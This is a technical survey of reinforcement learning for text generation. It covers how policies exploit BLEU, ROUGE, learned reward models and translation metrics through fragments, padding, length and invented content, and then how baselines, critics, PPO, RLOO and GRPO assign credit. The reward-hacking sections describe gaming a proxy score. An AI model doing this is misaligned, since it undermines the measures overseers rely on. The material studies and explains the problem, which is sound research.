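| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural ensemble before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural ensemble after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Wu and colleagues give three possible reasons why the translations read no better. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the 0.81 BLEU gain that remained after combining the models may have been too slight for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

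The neural ensemble beat the older system by 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 points on the human scale. If that rate held, another 0.81 BLEU points would add about 0.14 on the human scale, but the measured change was −0.02. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the test can't show which of the three explanations is right. Shen and colleagues' raters had preferred BLEU-trained translations, but on a language pair where BLEU rose by as much as seven points. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it might be improving only the metric.

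### Summaries that ended in fragments

Summarisation gave a clearer result. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model by maximum likelihood on about 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles. They then continued training it with either a ROUGE reward alone or a mixture of that reward and the maximum likelihood loss. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

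| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores wrote the least readable summaries by a wide margin. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins with two good sentences, then breaks into fragments and ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It also seems to say that Button finished ahead of a rival in a race he never started. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, was 50.0. The maximum likelihood model's readable summary of the same article scored 41.6.

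The definition of ROUGE-L, the score used as the reward, helps to explain the fragments. It is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is again "the committee approved the plan on Monday", the output "The committee. Approved. On Monday." has five matching words. With $m$ matching words, $c$ words in the output and $r$ in the reference, the F1 version of the score is

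$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r} = \frac{2 \times 5}{5 + 7} = 0.83$$

A sound paraphrase, "committee members backed the proposal on Monday", has four matching words and scores only 0.57.

By the same formula, adding a word raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching is greater than $m/(c+r)$, half the current score. At a score of 0.39, adding any word with a better than one-in-five chance of matching raises the expected score, whether or not the word belongs to a sentence. This may be why the summaries end in words such as "in" and "and". When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off in mid-sentence.

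This experiment showed that training on a metric can do harm, whereas Google's had left open whether it did any good. A year later, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) excluded the reward-only model's scores from its comparison, citing poor readability.

### Replacing the metric with human judgement

A reward model was meant to solve this problem. ROUGE rewards fragments because it only counts words shared with a reference text, but no reader would choose a summary ending in "In. And." over a complete one. A network trained on readers' choices should therefore learn to score fragments low. It also needs no reference text, so it can give a good paraphrase a high score.

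Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues wrote *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) partly because they thought rewards defined by a program were often poor proxies for the real goal. They asked people to choose the best of four summaries and used these judgements to train a reward model. They collected 60,000 judgements for each of two datasets, one of CNN and Daily Mail articles and the other, TL;DR, of Reddit posts. The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

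Raters preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But the policy had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Ziegler and colleagues call such models "smart copiers". The policy was smart in its choice of sentences. It copied the opening words of 28% of all Reddit posts, but of only 0.2% of those that began with a greeting or filler such as "hey" or "so". This selectivity may not have come from the reward, because GPT-2 skipped such openings before any training on the task. Raters also slightly preferred a trivial method that copied the first three sentences.

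Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by maximum likelihood. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the researchers suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy. The reward model may have predicted the raters' choices quite well, but those choices were a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. Human judgement had replaced ROUGE, and the fault now lay in the raters' choices and instructions rather than in the formula.

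### Over-optimising a reward model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) came from the same group at OpenAI, which now trained and supervised its raters much more closely and used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. This time the larger policy mostly wrote its own sentences, and raters still preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after a correction for length.

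They also tested how far a policy can pursue a reward model's score before the score stops tracking quality. They trained several policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, so that some moved much further from the starting model than others, and had people compare the results with human-written summaries. Small movements improved the summaries, but with larger ones quality fell while the predicted quality kept rising, which is called over-optimisation. One summary from the far end of the range reads "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Many others follow the same template, with the same misspellings, and end with a plea for help. They still convey the gist of the post, much as Paulus and colleagues' fragments contained the right words.

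Stiennon and colleagues note that the same thing happens with ROUGE, citing Paulus and colleagues. They also compared the two kinds of reward directly, using best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ summaries from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n$ as high as 2,048, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models, though it eventually declined under the learned reward too. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time when both summaries came from a model trained by maximum likelihood, but only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from the policy trained on human feedback. On the policy's summaries, the reward model still agreed with people's choices 62% of the time.

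Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

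$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4, and falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$. Because best-of-$n$ has a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the peak comes at about 150 samples. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, roughly in proportion to $d$.

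Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

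Random error in the reward model can't explain the peak. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the two have equal variance, the gold score would rise only half as much as the proxy score, but it would never fall. Stiennon and colleagues had pointed to one likely source of other errors, which is that a reward model is trained on only a narrow range of texts, while an optimised policy writes outside that range.

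The experiment leaves out errors in the labels. The gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and correct by definition, so the curves measure only how far a proxy departs from the gold model. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the problem lay with the human labelers, and their errors would add to the ones the curves measure.

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality with these algorithms, using GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The topic was still open in September 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier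 studies mostly took the reward model as given and did not examine how the amount of preference data limits how far a policy can move from the starting model.

### Longer answers

Length is among the easiest things for a policy to change in its output. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model tended to give longer summaries higher scores. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over maximum likelihood training.

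In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues examined how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from the length of answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack) and machine-generated preferences about conversations (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group.

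They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length, $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, where $L$ is a target number of tokens. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns 1, regardless of its content. Language models imitating human raters then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
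| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training on the formula, which ignores content, worked about as well as training on the reward model on all three datasets. The simulated raters may themselves favour long answers, but this can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways of filling space, such as repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

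Singhal and colleagues traced most of the bias towards longer answers to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, although people only slightly preferred longer answers. When they balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model had apparently learned little about these answers besides their length. Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, such as a stronger KL penalty or a deduction for length, often shortened the answers, but they remained longer than the starting model's, and some runs failed to learn at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation in those algorithms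 either, and suggests that it might even have made it worse.

### Neural metrics for translation

Translation researchers replaced BLEU with neural metrics, which are networks trained on human ratings of translations. BLEURT and COMET compare a translation with a reference, while quality estimation models need only the source sentence and the translation. Both kinds correlate with human judgement better than BLEU does, so they are attractive as rewards.

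He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used quality estimation as the reward. Their algorithm samples eight translations of each sentence, trains the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeats. In many of their experiments the score rose while the translations got worse. They credit Yan and colleagues (2023) with observing something similar when BLEURT was the reward.

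One example is a Chinese heading about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky. The quality estimation model gave a correct English translation a score of 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58 even though the task was to translate into English. Such errors were rare at first, but once the algorithm had selected a few of them as the best candidates, the translation model learned to produce more. In some runs, their number rose suddenly late in training.

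The worst case was a model with 1.3 billion parameters translating between Ukrainian, English and Czech. Its average COMET score rose by 2.4 points, from 71.2 to 73.6, while its BLEURT score fell by 18.0, from 59.4 to 41.4. Much of the output was in the wrong language. Judged by COMET alone, the model had improved, even though COMET was not the reward and had reference translations to compare with. BLEURT was a useful check here because the training had not optimised it. Yan and colleagues' result suggests that it would have been less reliable as the reward.

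He and colleagues remedied this with two simple rules, which excluded any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. In the same setting, BLEURT then rose to 65.9 and COMET to 79.3. These rules catch only errors that someone has already noticed, and He and colleagues say that invented content of a plausible length can still get through.

### Carried over, but not solved

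The warning about exploited metrics passed into RLHF most visibly through Paulus and colleagues' paper. Stiennon and colleagues cite it for the finding that optimising ROUGE does not reliably improve summaries, and they tested their own reward for the same weakness. They say their KL penalty is partly meant to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training. Gao and colleagues then plotted the effect of over-optimising a reward model as a curve. He and colleagues, working on translation, took the name "over-optimisation" from them for a problem first seen with BLEU and ROUGE.

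Google's human evaluation had less visible influence. Ziegler and colleagues cite the Google paper only in passing, in a list with Paulus and colleagues of earlier work that used formulas as rewards.

The effect on length is better described as a rediscovery. Nakov and colleagues had shown in 2012 that a flaw in a score can bias a whole system towards one length, and Paulus and colleagues had seen summaries grow to the maximum length when they optimized for ROUGE-2. Singhal and colleagues write that earlier RLHF papers had noticed answers getting longer but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In their own experiments, they traced the cause to the reward, as Nakov and colleagues had done, although the bias was now towards longer text.

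## Which token earned the reward

Paulus and colleagues' model wrote a summary of an article about Jenson Button that began with two good sentences and ended in fragments. REINFORCE would multiply every token's update by the same ROUGE score, so the good sentences and the fragments would all become more likely or all become less likely. Credit assignment is the problem of dividing credit or blame among the tokens.

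With enough samples, REINFORCE can work out which tokens earned the reward by averaging. Its updates raise the probability of a word that tends to appear in good summaries more often than they lower it, while the updates to irrelevant words cancel out. The updates are noisy, and the noise grows with the length of the text because each token's update also depends on all the other tokens. In 2016 some researchers tried to reduce the noise by estimating each token's value. Others kept one score per text and looked for a better baseline to subtract from it.

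### A critic that reads the reference

Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, trained a critic alongside the translation policy, which they call the actor. For an unfinished translation, the critic looks at every word in the vocabulary and predicts the reward still to come if the policy writes that word next and then continues as usual. If $\hat Q(a; y_{<t})$ is the prediction for word $a$, the policy's update on a sampled translation is

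$$\nabla J \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{V}} \hat Q(a; y_{<t})\, \nabla p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, so one sample also changes the probabilities of words the policy did not choose. Suppose the text so far is "the committee approved the", and the critic predicts 0.8 for "plan", 0.5 for "proposal" and 0.1 for "Monday". The update moves probability from "Monday" to "plan" even if the policy wrote "proposal". If the critic's predictions were exact, this update would average out to the true gradient. In practice they are not, so the method reduces noise but introduces some systematic error.

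The critic took the human reference translation as input, an advantage that is rare in reinforcement learning. This was possible because only the policy has to work without a reference after training.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained the critic to make its successive predictions agree. The target for the word at position $t$ is the reward for that word plus the average prediction one position later:

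$$q_t = r_t + \sum_{a \in \mathcal{V}} p_\theta(a \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \hat Q'(a; y_{\le t})$$

A critic trained this way learns largely from its own predictions, which can diverge. The predictions $\hat Q'$ therefore came from a copy of the critic that changed only slowly, and training failed without this lag. A penalty that pulled the predictions for all words towards their mean was about as important, because the critic otherwise gave very high values to words the policy rarely tried. Both networks also needed pretraining. The policy first trained by maximum likelihood, and the critic then learned to score the policy's translations before the two trained together.

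The table gives BLEU scores for translations produced by picking the most likely word at each step. In the English-French column, both reinforcement learning methods were also trained partly on the maximum likelihood loss.

| Training | German-English | German-English, stronger model | English-French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 19.33 | 25.82 | 29.33 |
| REINFORCE with a simple learned baseline | 20.92 | – | – |
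| REINFORCE with the critic as baseline | 22.24 | 27.42 | 29.83 |
| Actor-critic | 21.66 | 27.27 | 30.85 |

On German-English, the critic was slightly more useful as a baseline for REINFORCE than as a judge of individual words. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the small dataset, only 153,000 sentence pairs, was part of the reason. The actor-critic method fitted the training data much better and began to overfit, while the noise in REINFORCE helped prevent overfitting. On English-French, with 12 million pairs, the actor-critic method was ahead by a full point, but its lead over maximum likelihood shrank from 1.5 points to 0.4 when the system used beam search, which keeps several partial translations at once. Bahdanau and colleagues concluded from their own results and Google's that the noise in REINFORCE could often be reduced enough to make it practical.

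### Rewarding each word for its contribution

A single reward at the end gives the critic little to learn from, so Bahdanau and colleagues divided BLEU among the words. They scored every unfinished translation against the full reference and rewarded each word with the change in the score:

$$r_t = R(y_{\le t}) - R(y_{<t})$$

Suppose a three-word translation scores 0.1 after the first word, 0.3 after the second and 0.6 when complete. The rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the final score of 0.6.

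Using the partial scores themselves as rewards can give a worse translation a higher total reward. This translation would receive 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.0, while another with partial scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would receive 1.4 despite its lower final score. With increments, the second translation receives 0.5, 0 and −0.1, a total of 0.4, which is less than the first translation's 0.6.

The increments are an example of reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide a learner. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved when shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, by any rule at all. For each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$, add

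$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the original reward, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Every policy that was optimal before the change is still optimal afterwards, and no new ones become optimal. Conversely, any other bonus for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment or the bonus merely rescales the reward.

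For text, $\gamma$ is usually 1, and the proof takes one line. The added rewards telescope:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Bahdanau and colleagues used the partial BLEU score as the potential of an unfinished translation and set the potential of a finished one to zero. In the example, the original rewards are 0, 0 and 0.6. Shaping adds 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, which sum to zero. A word can receive an early bonus, but shaping subtracts it again by the end, so the total reward is still the final score. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of the theorem. Single steps around a loop can bring positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

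Potential-based reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that it also shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, which depends only on the starting states. The exact policy gradient therefore stays the same, so this kind of shaping can make learning less noisy but cannot give the policy a better goal.

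A short calculation shows where the reduction in noise comes from. When an algorithm uses increments, it updates the word at position $t$ with the sum of the rewards from that word onwards:

$$\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r_\tau = R(y) - R(y_{<t})$$

For the three words in the example, these sums are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Each is the final score minus the partial score before that word. Because that partial score depends only on the earlier words, shaping by increments in REINFORCE is equivalent to subtracting a baseline. This baseline is poor near the beginning of a sentence, where the partial score is close to zero however good the finished translation will be. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that shaping brought only moderate gains.

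### Comparing an output with the policy's other outputs

A good baseline predicts how well the policy usually does on a given input. Ranzato and colleagues had trained a small function to make this prediction. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, replaced the function with a measurement. For each image, the policy produces one caption $y$ by random sampling and another, $\hat y$, by picking the most likely word at each step, which is also how the finished system would write captions. The second caption's score serves as the baseline:

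$$\nabla J \approx \big(r(y) - r(\hat y)\big)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the system would produce in use. The method needs no second network, and its only extra computation is generating and scoring one more caption.

Rennie and colleagues trained on CIDEr, a captioning score that compares phrases with several human captions and gives more weight to rare ones. Averaged over four runs, their method reached 113.8, compared with 113.2 for a learned baseline and 110.4 for REINFORCE without a baseline, so most of the benefit came from having any baseline. They also tried variants that assigned credit word by word, but these brought no significant further gain in captioning. One variant had the policy complete each prefix greedily and used the score of that completion as the baseline for the next word.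 SeqGAN, a text-generating GAN from the same year, also completed prefixes to score them, but by random sampling.

Google's average of 15 sampled translations isn't strictly a valid baseline if it includes the translation being scored, because it then depends on that sample. Leaving the sample out solves this. With $k$ samples, the number that multiplies the update for sample $i$ becomes

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

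This is the leave-one-out baseline. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, used it to train a model that plans routes for the travelling salesman problem. Each sample serves both as training material and as part of the baseline for the others. In practice the two averages differ very little, since

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{k-1}{k}\, A_i$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of all $k$ rewards. Including the sample only shrinks the update, by a fifteenth when $k$ is 15, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for that.

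The policy from the first worked example shows how the baselines behave. It produces translations A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its expected reward is 0.48. Suppose it draws A twice, B once and C once:

| Output | Reward | Minus greedy output's reward | Minus mean of all four | Minus mean of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
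| B | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The greedy output is A, so drawing A changes nothing. B is slightly better than the policy's true average, but both sample means lower its probability because the four draws happened to include the rare C. This kind of error shrinks with more samples.

Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, compared the leave-one-out and greedy baselines on image captions, with five samples per image for both methods. Leave-one-out gave a higher CIDEr score with all four model designs. The gain was largest for a Transformer, from 126.6 to 129.6, and the gradients were less noisy throughout training. In five repeated runs of another model, leave-one-out scored higher every time, though the average gain was smaller, from 127.3 to 127.9. The number of samples mattered, since using one random caption as the baseline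 instead of the greedy one lowered CIDEr from 122.7 to 122.1. One random score is a noisier estimate of the average than the greedy score, though the greedy score may be biased.

### A test on stronger translation models

By 2018 translation researchers had several techniques to choose from but did not agree on which ones helped. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared them on Transformers, the network design that large language models still use. This group, from Sun Yat-sen University and Microsoft Research, is separate from Google's team. They trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs for English-German and about 24 million for English and Chinese, ran each setting at least five times, and averaged the BLEU scores.

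| Training | English-German | English-Chinese | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Beam search, one final reward | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| Beam search, shaped rewards | 27.04 | 34.28 | 24.47 |
| Random sampling, one final reward | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Random sampling, shaped rewards | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Random sampling, shaped rewards, learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |

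With random sampling, shaping added 0.01 to 0.02 points, and the learned baseline raised or lowered the score by at most 0.04. If shaping is a kind of baseline, it makes sense that the two would help, or fail to help, in the same settings.

The choice of training translations made a larger difference. Random sampling beat beam search by roughly 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues attributed this to variety, since beam search tends to return near-copies of one sentence. Sampling also has a mathematical advantage, because the REINFORCE update equals the true gradient on average only when outputs are drawn at random from the policy, which beam search does not do.

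Wu and colleagues note that their baseline result contradicts that of Ranzato and colleagues. They suggest that a trained translation model concentrates its probability on so few sentences that a single sample represents them well. The softmax derivative from the first worked example shows how this could reduce noise. When the policy samples a word of probability $p$, the update to that word's logit is the reward times $1 - p$. At a learning rate of 1, a reward of 1 moves the logit by 0.01 if $p$ is 0.99, but by almost 1 if $p$ is 0.0001, as in a model that guesses evenly among 10,000 words. A confident model makes small updates at most positions, so a baseline has less noise to remove.

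Any differences in these comparisons were likely to be small, because reinforcement learning added less than half a point in total. Other changes did more. Mixing in some of the maximum likelihood loss raised the Chinese-English score from 24.72 to 25.04. Adding large amounts of text in a single language, paired with machine translations, raised it to 26.13 before reinforcement learning and 26.73 after, the best published result on that test at the time.

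### Why RLHF started with a critic

The first RLHF systems for language models nevertheless used a critic. Ziegler and colleagues, and then Stiennon and colleagues, trained their policies with PPO. Both groups worked at OpenAI, which had published PPO in 2017 as a general algorithm for games and simulated robots, so it was an obvious choice. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, later groups treated PPO as the standard method because these influential papers had used it.

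PPO draws a batch of answers and then makes several updates on them, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote them. To keep the movement small, it maximises a clipped objective at every token:

$$\min\Big(f_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(f_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\Big), \qquad f_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the chosen token is than the policy's average choice at that point. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

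Given the text before token $t$, the critic predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, which is used to estimate the advantage. One estimate is the immediate reward plus the change in the prediction, $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. It has little noise but is biased by the critic's errors. Another is the reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisier but avoids that bias. PPO blends the two with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the first estimate and 1 the second. The first estimate has the same form as a shaped reward, with the critic's prediction as the potential.

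In RLHF the reward model scores only complete answers, so the critic must be trained to estimate the expected reward of every prefix from a single score per answer. The critic also adds to memory use, since PPO usually needs four models loaded at once: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the critic.

### The return of simple baselines

ReMax, introduced in 2023, removed the critic by using the greedy answer's reward as the baseline. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) says the name combines REINFORCE and argmax, the operation that picks the most likely token. According to the survey, ReMax relies on three features of RLHF: generating an answer is fast, each token leads to a known next state, and the reward is given for the whole answer. All three were also true of image captioning, where Rennie and colleagues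 had already used the same baseline.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics and later used for R1, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Every token in answer $i$ receives this advantage. The numerator is the same as with Google's 2016 baseline. In the example with four translations, the standard deviation is 0.21, and the advantages become −0.73, −0.73, −0.24 and 1.70. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a share $p$ of correct answers in the group, a correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This advantage is 1 when half of 16 answers are correct and 3.9 when only one is. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and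 the policy learns nothing from the rewards on that prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic. DeepSeek's stated reasons were that a critic is usually about as large as the policy, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token.

Ahmadian and colleagues recommend REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) for RLHF. They take the estimator from Kool and colleagues and apply it to whole answers.

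### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues removed the parts of PPO one at a time. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries and on HH, Anthropic's set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH.

They first varied $\lambda$ for Llama. The more PPO relied on the critic's predictions, the lower the reward the policy reached, and the best setting was $\lambda = 1$, which has the most noise. They then found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch on average, so the policy seldom moved far enough for clipping to matter. Switching it off either slightly improved the results or left them unchanged.

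PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping or probability ratio is what Ahmadian and colleagues call the vanilla policy gradient. It treats each token as a separate action and learns a baseline for every prefix. Their plain REINFORCE instead treats the whole answer as one action and uses the running average of all past rewards as its baseline. They used GPT-4 to judge the final answers against human-written summaries for TL;DR and against the dataset's preferred answers for HH.

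| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Average length on HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 tokens |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 tokens |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 tokens |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 tokens |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 tokens |

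In the table, the vanilla policy gradient's win rates are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 percentage points higher than PPO's. The smallest gap is slightly below the 3.2% that Ahmadian and colleagues report. The largest is the least convincing, because the Llama policy trained with PPO wrote answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, which looks more like a failed run than a fair test of the algorithm. A judge may also prefer longer answers for their length alone, as Singhal and colleagues' results suggest. The two smaller gaps still favour the simpler method.

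The rows below PPO are more informative about credit assignment. REINFORCE gives every token in an answer the same credit, yet it did at least as well as the vanilla policy gradient, which estimates a separate baseline for each prefix. RLOO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, brought a larger improvement than either, but it also had two or four times as many answers per prompt to learn from.

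Comparing RLOO with RAFT tests whether the baseline itself was responsible. RAFT generates the same number of answers but trains only on the best one, by maximum likelihood. RLOO performed better in every setting, and in the Pythia experiments it matched or beat RAFT with two samples to RAFT's four. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell more. Noise can easily change which answer ranks first, and so which one RAFT trains on, while RLOO still learns from all of them.

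### An old warning that no longer held

The warning that REINFORCE is too noisy for text no longer held for these models. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the concentrated predictions of a strong pretrained model. Their history needs correcting on one point, because Ranzato and colleagues and Bahdanau and colleagues both began reinforcement learning from policies already trained by maximum likelihood, so their models were weak by later standards but not random. Wu and colleagues had given almost the same explanation in 2018 for translation models without any general pretraining, in a paper that Ahmadian and colleagues cite. The warning was therefore already out of date for good translation models when the first RLHF systems for text adopted a critic.

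RLHF carried over baselines from earlier work. Ahmadian and colleagues credit Kool and colleagues for RLOO, and Kool, van Hoof and Welling's *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020) in turn credits a 2016 paper by Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende. Luo had brought the same estimator from that 2016 paper into captioning four years before RLOO reached RLHF. It is less certain that ReMax's greedy baseline came from captioning, since two groups could easily have arrived at such a simple formula independently. ReMax is still in use as a comparison in *SPPO* (2026), which proposes a version of PPO for whole answers and uses ReMax to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

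### Rewards for steps of reasoning

In an answer thousands of tokens long, one wrong step can spoil a solution that was correct up to that point. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. In 2023 OpenAI researchers trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions. Given many solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

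Choosing among finished solutions is safer than training on their scores, because a policy in training can learn to exploit the scores. Suppose every plausible step earns 0.9. A three-step solution earns 2.7, while one padded to ten steps earns 9, even if both end with the same answer. These rewards are not differences in a potential, so under the shaping theorem nothing guarantees that adding them leaves the best policy unchanged.

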